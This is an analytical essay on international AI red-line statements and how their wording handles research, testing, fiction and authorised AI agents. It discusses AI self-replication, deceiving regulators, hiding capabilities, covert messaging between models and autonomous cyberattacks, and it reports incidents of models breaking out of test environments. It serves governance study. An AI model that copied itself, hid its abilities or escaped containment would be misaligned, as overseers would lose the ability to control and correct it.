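# Exceptions for Research, Testing, Fiction and Authorised Agents in International AI Red-Line Statements

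## What the red-line statements are and which activities they leave unclear

An AI red line is a proposed worldwide prohibition on a particular use, behaviour or capability of artificial intelligence. Common candidates are AI systems that copy themselves without permission, carry out serious cyberattacks, or help people design biological weapons. Since 2023, groups of scientists and campaigners have issued public statements that list such prohibitions or urge governments to agree on them. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign, defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

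Some ordinary and useful activities resemble what these statements prohibit. A novelist may want a chatbot to pretend to be human. A safety institute may need to know whether a model can copy itself, and the direct way to find out is to ask it to try. None of the statements has a general exemption for fiction, safety research or authorised AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision), though several individual prohibitions contain conditions.

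### The statements and who signed them

Most of the texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Four people convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the search company Baidu. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives those dates. Many copies of the statement are dated 31 October, the day of the press release.

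Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces in English and Chinese. They asked governments to register powerful models and to require independent audits of the developers. They also recommended "clear red lines" and said operators should have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. They did not propose where to draw the lines.

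That came five months later, in Beijing, on 10–11 March 2024. The hosts were the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines, which concern self-copying and self-improvement, the undue pursuit of power, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging autonomous cyberattacks, and the deception of designers or regulators. The participants called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed alongside the four founders, as did people from Chinese industry, including the founder of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research. On the second day the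 scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by the organisers' own account.

The Venice meeting of 5–8 September 2024, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Berggruen Institute, added no red lines. Instead, the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. By then the signatories included people from outside computer science. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, as did Sam Bowman, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, according to the signatory lists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

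The Safe AI Forum and its partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, held a meeting on deception by AI systems in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. About thirty people, including Hinton, the four founders and Fudan University researcher Xudong Pan, signed a statement calling for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI must never do and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. A special edition of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, calls the statement the "Shanghai Consensus" and says it was signed on the sidelines of that year's World AI Conference.

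The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, but was not publicised until weeks later. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese notice of 27 May, gives those dates, names the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as hosts, and includes the full statement in Chinese and English. An English notice, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), followed on 3 June. The signatories of the London statement set out priorities against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, rather than a list of bans. These include tests before release, early access for "validated defenders", and limits that would keep the most dangerous biological capabilities in the hands of users such as researchers at vetted institutions. Those measures presuppose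 that some people may properly work with capabilities that others should not have.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has a different origin and much broader support. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance non-profit) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had also been a partner in the first IDAIS meeting. The Global Call's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as supporters at launch, including ten Nobel laureates. According to its website, the call had more than 300 individual and 90 organisational supporters by the middle of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers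 call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported on the day of the launch that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed but those companies' chief executives had not, and that many of the signatories had also signed the Beijing statement.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a short text that asks governments for an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. It does not name the lines. Examples appear only in the question-and-answer part of the website, where the organisers offer six possible red lines on uses of AI and four on its behaviour. The organisers add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Signing the call therefore does not mean endorsing the example about chatbots that pose as humans, or any wording about exceptions. The signatories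 of the Beijing list, by contrast, endorsed the prohibitions themselves.

### Legal status

None of these texts binds a state, because no government is a party to any of them. The signatories are individuals and, for the Global Call, private organisations as well. A few hold public posts. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed in Venice, but her signature did not commit Singapore. The Global Call's organisers describe their campaign as "civil society-led" and treat a treaty as a future step. They say it should have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. They do not mention exceptions among those elements.

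For now, a novelist or a laboratory cannot break a red line in any legal sense, so the lack of exceptions does them no harm. The wording still matters because later documents borrow from earlier ones. The Venice signatories referred back to the Beijing list, and the Global Call's organisers cite Chinese and American scientists as the authority for their example on self-replication. Diplomats drafting a treaty could copy the existing wording, and the treaty would then have the same gaps.

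### Bans on capabilities, behaviour and uses

The statements mix different kinds of prohibition, and an exception has a different effect on each. A capability ban covers what a system is able to do, a behaviour ban covers what it does, and a use ban covers what people do with it.

Red lines are usually divided into two categories. The World Economic Forum (2025), for instance, distinguishes harmful uses of AI by humans from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The Global Call's organisers use the same categories, but explain "behaviors" as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capability. Conflating behaviour with capability is harmless for most purposes, but it causes problems in testing.

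Suppose researchers suspect that a model could copy itself to another computer, so they instruct it to try, and it succeeds. Under a capability ban, the model was already in breach before the test revealed it. An exception for testing would protect the researchers only if it also allowed them to keep a forbidden model long enough to examine it. Under a behaviour ban, the test itself causes the breach. A use ban would apply to the researchers, because they put the model to a forbidden purpose.

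The Venice signatories proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model above such a threshold would face stricter testing and would need a safety case, a documented argument that its design is safe. Crossing the threshold would not by itself be a violation, so the proposal partly separates having a dangerous capability from breaching a red line.

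### Exceptions and built-in conditions

A drafter can narrow a prohibition with an exception or a built-in condition. An exception is a separate provision that permits something the prohibition would otherwise cover. For example, in the park rules "No vehicles may enter. Ambulances may enter in an emergency," the second sentence is an exception. A built-in condition limits what the prohibition itself covers. Under the rule "No vehicles may enter without a permit," a van with a permit needs no exception because the prohibition does not cover it.

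A built-in condition and an exception often produce the same result, but a condition narrows only the sentence that contains it, whereas an exception can apply to a whole list. The Global Call's example on self-replication covers systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". That condition doesn't protect a security team whose AI agent breaks into a computer with the owner's consent, because the Global Call lists cyberattacks as a separate example with different wording. The burden of proof can also differ. In many legal settings, the party relying on an exception must show that it applies, while the party alleging a breach must show that the act fell within the prohibition, including any built-in conditions.

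### Four test cases

Four situations make the problem concrete. Each is lawful or at least defensible on its face, and each resembles something on the lists.

Case A concerns fiction. A novelist is working on a scene in which one character accuses another, who is human, of being a machine. She questions a chatbot playing the accused character, and it denies being a machine. She knows throughout that she is talking to software, and no one else takes part. One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit systems that deceive users into believing they are dealing with a human.

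In case B, a government institute tests whether a new model can copy itself. Staff place it on a network with no outside connection, give it access to a second machine, and tell it to transfer its own files there. They record the result and delete any copy it makes. The statements' own signatories want this general type of work. The Beijing group asked for investment in red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and the London group asked governments to build the capacity to evaluate dangerous capabilities. However, the case assumes an isolated network, which real testers have not always had. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), a news report of 13 October, describes an open letter from scientists including Hinton and Bengio who want advanced models kept off external networks at first. The report mentions incidents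 in which models bypassed poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems.

Case C is an authorised security test. A company, with written approval from its management, tells an AI agent to break into the company's own network wherever it can and report how. Security professionals have long done this by hand. The agent uses the methods a criminal would use, so an observer who saw only its actions could not tell the test from a real attack. The company's permission distinguishes the two, and it can give that permission only for systems it controls. The approval would not cover anything the agent did in a supplier's network.

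In Case D, a laboratory lets its current model do much of the work of building the next one. The model writes code, runs experiments and proposes changes to the training method. Human staff review the results and sign off before training starts and again before release. The Beijing signatories included the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" in their red line on self-copying and self-improvement, so the successor model plainly falls within its subject matter. The red line also includes a condition about human involvement, but it is unclear how much involvement a signature at the end amounts to.

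The cases raise three questions about the statements. Did the drafters leave out exceptions on purpose? They may have feared that a clause for research or testing would become a loophole, or they may have been writing short texts for public release and not considered fiction. If states adopted the prohibitions as they stand, how would governments and courts decide a case like B or C without written exceptions? And what has happened under earlier treaties with flat bans, both those with written exceptions and those without? This last question is relevant because the Global Call's organisers cite the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents for what they want on AI.

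## What the texts say, clause by clause

Two prohibitions on the same danger can affect laboratory research differently. A rule that no AI system may be "able to" attack computers applies even to a system that is only being tested, whereas a rule against only the "deployment" of such a system, which normally means putting it into service, lets researchers build and examine one. Many of the red lines also contain a few words that narrow them, and the answers to most questions about authorised work depend on those words.

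### The five Beijing red lines

The Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety uses one sentence for each red line, except the one on self-copying, which has a second sentence extending it to new systems.

| Red line | Operative words | Built-in condition | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | "able to copy or improve itself" | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Capability |
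| Power seeking | "take actions" that increase its power and influence | "unduly" | Behaviour |
| Weapons | "increase the ability of actors" to design such weapons; also covers breaches of the treaties on biological and chemical arms | "substantially" | Mixed: the system's effect on what people can do |
| Cyberattacks | "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" | "autonomously"; serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capability |
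| Deception | "able to" make designers or regulators misjudge whether it could or would cross another red line | "consistently" | Capability |

Only the first red line mentions permission. "Unduly" in the second may also allow exceptions, since it implies that some gains in power are acceptable. A company that gives its AI agent a larger budget has increased the agent's power, but few people would call that undue. The signatories did not say who should judge whether an increase is undue.

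The conditions in the other three lines concern severity, frequency or independence. "Autonomously" excludes hacking tools that a person steers at each step, and the harm threshold excludes nuisance attacks. Neither condition exempts a security test that a company has requested. The red line concerns what an agent can do, and an agent that can break into a network with the owner's consent can usually break into a similar network without it.

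The permission in the first line, "without explicit human approval and assistance", can be read in two ways. It may describe the forbidden ability, meaning that no system should be able to copy itself on its own. A human's approval of one particular copy would then change nothing if the system could have made the copy anyway. Or it may apply to the whole prohibition, so that people may approve the creation of a self-copying system. A laboratory could then build such a model for an experiment without violating the line. The first reading is the more natural English, though the second is more convenient for researchers.

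The weapons line is also ambiguous. Its last words could mean that no system should help others violate the weapons conventions, or that no system should violate them itself. The second reading would be odd, since the conventions bind states. Both conventions allow peaceful work with pathogens and chemicals, so a drafter could argue that work they allow doesn't cross this part of the red line. The part about designing weapons, however, isn't tied to the conventions.

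Despite its title, the deception line covers only what designers and regulators believe about whether a system could or would cross the other four red lines, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund. It could affect safety researchers, who sometimes train a model to hide its abilities so they can check whether their detection methods work. They know what they have built, so the model has arguably not misled its designers. But if they sent it to a regulator for a blind trial and it fooled the regulator every time, it would have the prohibited ability.

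All five sentences have the AI system as their subject, and none mentions a person who does something forbidden, so the wording gives no basis for excusing a tester or an author with a good purpose. The statement mentions people later, where the signatories set out how governments should enforce the list. They wanted countries to make market access depend on rules that would prevent the "development and deployment" of systems that breach red lines. The word "development" matters for a laboratory because a model must exist before anyone can test it.

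The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, made the list stricter. It described a call to prohibit the development of systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This wording replaces the condition about human approval with "autonomously", covers systems that can seek power rather than only those that do, and drops "unduly". A press summary has to be short, but a diplomat who worked from this one would start with fewer conditions than the scientists had signed.

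### Beijing's demand for testing

The signatories also asked for tests that some of their red lines seem to forbid. They wanted researchers to develop ways to measure the red lines before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross one. They called for investment in red teaming and in automated evaluation of models, with "appropriate human oversight". They put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, for instance through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

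Guarantees and proofs would avoid the difficulty, since proving a theorem about a model doesn't require letting it attack a computer. But they are a distant prospect for today's chatbots. An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives two reasons. The inner workings of large language models are too opaque for confident predictions, and a model that learns by imitating people may well cross the line. That leaves empirical evaluation, which for a cyber capability means giving the model something to break into.

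The Beijing statement calls for red teaming, so its signatories probably didn't mean to ban it, and the rules of treaty interpretation give this kind of context some weight. But that doesn't settle what happens when a test finds that a model has crossed a red line. Testers who examine a model well short of the line never possess a forbidden system. They do if the model turns out to be over it, and the statement has no provision for keeping such a model.

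The problem is worse under the earlier Oxford statement. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI text, its signatories wanted the most advanced developers to demonstrate compliance during training as well as before deployment, so a test could detect a violation partway through a training run. Taken literally, their demand that operators shut down every copy would then cover the copy researchers needed to find out what had gone wrong.

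### The Global Call's examples

The examples in the question-and-answer section of the Global Call for AI Red Lines website are worded differently, as each one forbids people to do something with AI. The table shows the ten examples as they stood in July 2026, in the organisers' two groups.

| Example | What people may not do | Built-in condition | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listed as uses** | | | |
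| Nuclear command | Delegate launch authority or command-and-control decisions to AI | "critical", for decisions other than launch | Use |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Deploy or use weapon systems that kill people | "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability" | Use |
| Mass surveillance | Use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | None | Use |
| Human impersonation | Use or deploy systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human | "without disclosing their AI nature" | Use |
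| Children's safety | Use AI to generate child sexual abuse material, or to facilitate certain interactions with minors | For interactions only: "hidden or manipulative" | Use |
| Superhuman persuasion | Deploy systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts | Only where someone uses them to manipulate large populations | Use, tied to a capability |
| **Listed as behaviours** | | | |
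| Cyber | Release agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure | "uncontrolled" | Use, tied to a capability |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploy systems that facilitate their development or violate the weapons conventions | None | Use, tied to the system's effect |
| Self-replication | Develop or deploy systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves | "without explicit human authorization" | Capability |
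| Termination | Develop systems that people cannot shut down immediately | Only if people have lost meaningful control | Capability |

The organisers call the last four examples red lines on behaviour, but none is simply a ban on something an AI system does. Two prohibit people from deploying or releasing certain systems, which helps testers. The example on weapons of mass destruction has no exception for research, but it doesn't apply to someone who checks whether an unreleased model would help with a chemical weapon, because they haven't deployed it. Only the self-replication and termination examples extend to development.

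In the self-replication example, the organisers changed the Beijing wording. They replaced "approval and assistance" with "authorization", so humans must still approve but no longer have to help. They also replaced "improve" with "significantly improving", which leaves out small gains, and omitted the sentence about creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Elsewhere on the same page, they describe the Beijing line as a restriction on systems that replicate or evolve "without human oversight". This is another standard, because someone can oversee a process without approving each step.

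#### What changed between September 2025 and July 2026

The campaign launched with eight examples, four on uses and four on behaviours. By July 2026 the organisers had added examples on children's safety and superhuman persuasion and expanded the one on cyberattacks, without changing the wording of the other seven. They report that children's safety and mass manipulation came up independently at all six workshops they held after the launch, which probably explains the additions.

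The persuasion example covers only a system that is more persuasive than human experts and that someone is using to manipulate large numbers of people at once. A laboratory experiment with a few hundred informed volunteers would not qualify.

The children's safety example, by contrast, forbids using AI to produce child sexual abuse material and has no wording about deployment or permission that would exclude testing. A tester checking an image generator's safeguards against such material would normally try to get past them, and if the safeguards failed, the test would produce the prohibited material.

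The change to the cyber example is the most confusing. The 2025 version was one sentence against the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and "uncontrolled" left plenty of room for supervised security work. The organisers have since added that the prohibition includes "at minimum" three things:

- mass social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords and the like) that AI puts within the reach of novices
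- autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, from first reconnaissance to final damage
- the discovery and exploitation of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix yet exists, at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles"

These three items are attacks and activities, but the sentence they expand is about releasing agents. If "uncontrolled release" still applies to all three, little has changed. If each item stands alone, the list would cover a security team that found and tested flaws faster than software makers could repair them, even though the team's job is to find flaws before criminals do.

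### Prohibitions "under any circumstances"

Strictly speaking, these conditions are consistent with the campaign's definition of red lines as things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", because a rule can define an act narrowly and then forbid it absolutely. For example, "No self-replication without human authorization, ever" is a coherent rule that does not forbid authorized replication.

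The definition makes it difficult to add exceptions later. A separate clause permitting a prohibited act for research would contradict the phrase "under any circumstances". Any room for authorised work therefore has to come from the conditions within the prohibition itself, and some examples have none. The clearest are the bans on mass surveillance and on generating abuse material, where "under any circumstances" would apply literally.

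The organisers are less strict in one of their illustrations. They say AI companies have already begun to apply behavioural red lines, and quote an OpenAI rule for models above a critical level of hacking ability. The rule requires the company to "halt further development" only until it has specified adequate safeguards. The organisers leave the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats, so the ten examples are a starting point for negotiation. A treaty could end up closer to the OpenAI rule than to the campaign's definition.

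### The later IDAIS statements

The Shanghai signatories of July 2025 moved from restricting what AI systems can do towards restricting what they do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety summary describes their red lines as limits on actions AI must never take, and AI Safety in China calls them "behavioral". The signatories also said that some existing systems already had "the capability and propensity", meaning both the ability and the tendency, to undermine their creators' attempts at control. A rule about actions can allow a system with a worrying ability that it doesn't use, while the Beijing red line on deception leaves much less room for such a system.

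The Shanghai group wanted governments to require red teaming, along with safety evaluations and monitoring before and after deployment. Required red teaming is awkward to combine with a rule that prohibits actions, because a successful red team causes the breach it was looking for.

The London statement of April 2026 avoids this difficulty because its signatories did not propose prohibitions of this kind. The English text that Tsinghua University published never uses the phrase "red line". Under their proposal, governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted a legal compact behind these thresholds because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They added that delays were "not necessarily permanent". Developers would check users' identities, and early access would let defenders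 repair weaknesses before the model became widely available.

The biological measures are similar. They would limit who may use datasets and the most dangerous capabilities until society has better defences. Authorities would get early access for evaluation, under tiers like the biosafety levels that laboratories already use. The signatories also say defensive research should avoid "advancing offensive capabilities as a byproduct".

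The London signatories said that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that some could carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. All four IDAIS founders signed both the London and Beijing statements. If the London signatories are right, some models may already be over the Beijing line on cyberattacks, depending on how much human direction the attacks need. A flat ban would then apply to models already in use, while the London approach would control who may use them and how.

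The London statement hardly addresses self-copying or self-improvement. It mentions loss of control over autonomous systems only as a future risk, of which the cyber problem should serve as a warning. It does not mention chatbots that pretend to be human. The Beijing list and the Global Call remain the relevant texts on these subjects.

### When a user gives the order

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council write that an unacceptable behaviour remains unacceptable when a human has requested it. Their example is an agent that spies through webcams because this would help with a legitimate task. Permission can still matter in their scheme, but it has to come from someone entitled to give it, such as the person in front of the webcam.

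The headings in the council members' list of nine possible red lines omit conditions that appear elsewhere in the text. Under "No breaking into computer systems", the text condemns only "unauthorized" access. Under "No self-replication", the list bans AI systems from "autonomously" creating copies, and the word "unauthorized" appears in the introduction instead. The line on weapons of mass destruction covers help to "malicious actors", which leaves out defenders and regulators. The Beijing wording would include them because it says only "actors".

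One item has something like a real exception. It bars AI systems from physically harming humans autonomously, "except (possibly) in explicitly authorized contexts" such as regulated military use under the laws of war. The hesitation is understandable, because the council members also wanted red lines to apply consistently across contexts. They admitted that not every item on their list met all their criteria, and they did not recommend putting any item into law.

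The OECD.AI article draws the same distinction between uses and behaviours but makes the second category stricter. A behavioural red line should be built into the system's design so that the system doesn't cross it "even if explicitly instructed to do so". In one example, a model must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, but the next sentence says it must never give such help to "an unauthorised user". These rules conflict if any users are authorised. Refusing all requests would stop a government biosecurity laboratory from using the model for this work. An exception for authorised users would allow it, but only if the model could tell who was asking.

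The article also shows how making a red line testable can remove a condition. "Unduly" is too vague for an engineer to measure, so the article suggests replacing the Beijing phrase on power seeking with something like taking an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That's more precise, but it also covers an agent that installs useful software because its user told it to. The article offers a list of special cases as an alternative, which could restore the missing permissions one at a time.

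### Cases A to D under the literal wording

The Beijing list doesn't cover the novelist in Case A, since she is neither a designer nor a regulator and the chatbot's lie has nothing to do with red lines. The Global Call's impersonation example comes closer, but it concerns systems that deceive users into believing they are talking to a human, and she doesn't believe that. A notice in the chat program saying that the user is talking to an AI would also count as disclosure, whatever the character says afterwards.

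The outcome depends on her being the only person involved. If she put the character in an online game and let strangers talk to it without telling them it was an AI, the same dialogue would deceive users, even if she called the game fiction.

The OECD.AI article's wording would prohibit an AI from playing a human character at a user's request. An AI system "must not claim to be a real person", and the user's instructions make no difference because the limit is part of the design. The next sentence, however, concerns statements that mislead users, and that wording would allow the role-play. A developer who had to choose between the two would probably build the simpler rule, and the character could then never deny being a machine.

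**Case B, the self-copying test.** The copy that the model makes in the test does not breach the Beijing wording, because staff approved it and supplied the second machine, which is approval and assistance on any reading. But the line concerns the model's ability to copy itself without approval, which staff can only infer from an approved test. A model that moves its own files when told to could probably do so unprompted if it had the same access. On an isolated network it has no such access, so whether it crosses the line also depends on whether "AI system" means the model alone or the model together with the barriers around it.

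Under the Global Call's example, the institute has done nothing wrong because it neither developed nor deployed the model. The company that trained the model may have done something wrong, because "development" applies before anyone puts the model into service. That would give the company a reason not to let the institute run the test.

The Beijing wording is strictest on authorised work in **Case C, the authorised break-in**. The company's written approval doesn't affect whether the agent is "able to" carry out damaging attacks autonomously. The test may cause no loss, and one could say that a break-in with the owner's consent isn't a cyberattack, but both points concern what happened in the test rather than what the agent can do. An agent good enough to be worth hiring against a well-defended network is likely to have crossed the red line before the test starts.

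The Global Call's 2025 wording gives the opposite answer, because running an agent under supervision inside one's own network is not an "uncontrolled release". The 2026 additions make this less certain if the network belongs to an electricity company. The test could then look just like an autonomous attack on hardened critical infrastructure, and the company would have to rely on "uncontrolled" still applying to the whole example. The World Economic Forum's version is easier to apply because it forbids unauthorised access. The agent complies while it is in the company's own network and breaks the rule as soon as it enters a supplier's.

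In Case D, a model helps build its successor. The Beijing line covers the successor, so the laboratory must meet its condition of human approval and assistance. Staff give explicit approval when they sign off, and reviewing the results is probably assistance, though a reviewer who approves everything within a minute adds very little. The line concerns what the model is able to do, so a signature isn't enough if the model could have started the training run without it. A laboratory that technically blocks training until a person approves it is in a much stronger position than one that only has a policy of asking.

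The Global Call's example is more lenient because it requires only authorisation, not human help. A laboratory could automate the whole process and still comply as long as somebody explicitly authorised it. It's also unclear whether the example's phrase "improving themselves" covers building a different model. The scientists in Beijing had covered that case in their second sentence, which the Global Call's organisers did not carry over.

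## What the authors, critics and governments have said about exceptions

Drafters might leave exceptions out of a red-line statement for any of three reasons. They may reject them as loopholes, expect diplomats to write them later, or never have considered them. All three would produce the same short list of prohibitions, so the wording can't show which applies. Better evidence comes from the organisers' statements about the drafting and from what came up when experts discussed the lines at length.

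Each explanation predicts different evidence. People who reject exceptions usually warn against them, and would be unlikely to write a condition such as "without explicit human authorization", which lets someone permit the dangerous act. People who leave the matter to negotiators would call their wording provisional, say who should finish it and, if they had exceptions in mind, probably list them among the points to settle. People who had not thought about exceptions would leave them out of even long discussions of loopholes, and might demand tests that their own prohibitions forbid.

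### The organisers' explanation

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines say on their website that the definition of each line must come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They want experts and diplomats to develop proposals in the fields that AI makes more dangerous. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began a list of possible AI misuses in a March 2026 report.

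Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety and was one of the campaign's lead organisers, was franker when he answered critics shortly after the launch on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He wrote that the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and had to come from a dedicated negotiation. He thought that putting a specific red line in the call would probably have ended the project. Even the core team had been unsure about the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good.

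UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons. Segerie replied that the campaign had not been advocating this red line, and that some red lines were useless or worse.

All this is good evidence that the organisers left the wording to negotiators, but weaker evidence that they also left the question of exceptions to them, because he did not say what was wrong with the harmful versions. One version may have been so broad that it would have stopped a safety institute from testing a model, or too weak to stop anyone. The organisers also do not include exceptions among the elements of a future treaty.

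The organisers also had a tactical reason to say little. They hesitated over using the word "extinction" and dropped it because, Segerie explained, most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed. A research clause might have caused similar trouble, because signatories who agreed that self-copying AI was dangerous would also have had to agree on who may build it for study. They included both AI company employees and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and might not have agreed.

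Segerie also suggested that a treaty could leave the technical details of its red lines to a technical body, which would update them as the science changed. Exceptions might then end up in the technical rules, which would be easier to revise than the treaty. The body could, for example, define "replicating" narrowly enough to leave out a copy made on an isolated test network, but it could not permit something that the treaty itself had banned in all circumstances.

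The stricter lines he offered as examples differ in how they would affect researchers. One would ban the deployment of any system that a panel of experts judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone, but laboratories could still study such a system. Another, which he took from a Vatican letter, would ban the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. That line would also restrict laboratory research, and it leaves open which experiments researchers could run to reach that consensus.

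He also pointed to an OpenAI threshold for AI that improves itself. A model crosses it if, for several months, it produces a new generation of models in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In Case D, where a model does much of the work of building its successor, speed alone would trigger the halt, even with the staff's signature.

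Other people drafted the Beijing statement, so these remarks don't explain it. Its signatories promised to build on their list of red lines, so they may have left some work for later, but they didn't promise to add exceptions.

### The LessWrong dispute

The most persistent critic, LessWrong user habryka, argued that the campaign's examples were not red lines. By a red line he meant a threshold that everyone can recognise and that brings drastic action when crossed. He thought that AI had arguably already crossed the proposed line on weapons of mass destruction, and that people were already using AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans. He added that models kept doing better on self-replication tests, with no natural point at which to stop them.

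To make the point, he wrote three bad red lines in the campaign's style, which would ban AI that threatens a substantial fraction of jobs, AI that communicates inaccurate things, and AI that takes water from communities with a shortage. He could not find a difference in kind between these and the real examples. He also feared that people had signed the call with drastically different things in mind, which would cause conflict later.

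His objection was about clarity, but it also affects exceptions. If nobody can say when a model becomes "capable of" replicating itself, an institute can't tell whether its test needs an exception, and a regulator can't tell what it would be permitting. Vague lines would also help a developer who wanted to describe dangerous work as a test.

Segerie conceded that the lines on AI behaviour had a grey area and that negotiating them could be painful. But he argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, he wrote, the red line is a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He said regulators could have set the number ten times higher or lower, but the important thing is that they chose one.

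He is right that an arbitrary line can work, as speed limits do. But a numerical limit only sets how much danger is too much. A rule about permission is needed to distinguish a security firm that breaks into a client's network from a criminal who does the same thing with the same tool, and neither man discussed one.

One reader thought the examples on self-replication and termination could cover harmless software, such as evolutionary algorithms, which search for solutions by copying and altering candidate answers, and control systems designed never to switch off. Someone replied that a few typed commands or a power cut would stop almost any of these systems, and that the copying stays contained.

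Another reader asked how the line on self-improvement would work when laboratories already use AI to write code and run evaluations. The reader feared that if the line covered only fully autonomous improvement, a laboratory might comply by having a person automatically approve the AI's decisions, without slowing anything down. This is nearly the same problem as in Case D.

The organisers therefore knew early on about the objection that the lines were too broad, but they kept the wording on self-replication and termination when they revised their examples. They may have wanted those lines broad, or they may have thought negotiators should work out the details.

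### The Athens Roundtable

A closed meeting in London on 4 December 2025 was a much better opportunity to discuss exceptions. It was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law that The Future Society organises. The Future Society published an account of the meeting, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. The 76 participants came from 16 countries and included staff of national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. They named risks that should never be permitted, then discussed how to define and enforce the corresponding red lines.

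The participants spoke on condition that nobody would be quoted by name. The organisers transcribed and anonymised the discussion and analysed it with software. They caution that the red lines in their report drew notable support but not full consensus. The report may leave out remarks that only one person made, so participants may have raised topics that don't appear in it.

#### Outright bans

Several of the proposals were stricter than the Global Call's examples:

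- an outright ban on models that autonomously update their own weights, the numbers that training sets, while in operation
- an outright ban on deploying models that can hide messages to each other inside ordinary-looking output
- no direct access for advanced models to critical infrastructure, where AI could recommend actions but never execute them without human intervention
- technical barriers to stop models producing formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that someone could use to make weapons
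- a strict prohibition on output that encourages or reinforces ideas of suicide, self-harm or harm to others

If the client in Case C were an electricity company, the infrastructure ban would cover the authorised break-in, because the agent would have direct access to the company's systems. The ban would allow the agent to act with human intervention, but perhaps only if somebody approved each step, which the client hired the agent to avoid.

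The participants aimed the weapons proposal at malicious actors, but a barrier in the model would stop everyone, including a chemist working on an antidote. The last proposal is the most likely to affect fiction. Read literally, it covers a chatbot playing a villain who urges a murder, because that output encourages harm to others. The participants did not distinguish between portraying such encouragement and giving it.

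In one case their wording was more lenient towards testers than the Global Call's. It said that "publicly deployed" systems must not be able to generate child sexual abuse material, so a team checking an unreleased image generator would not break the rule. The organisers of the Global Call added their own example on this subject at roughly the same time, without that limit. They may have had a reason, but the difference looks more like an accident of drafting than a decision to forbid safety tests.

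#### Exemptions that the participants feared

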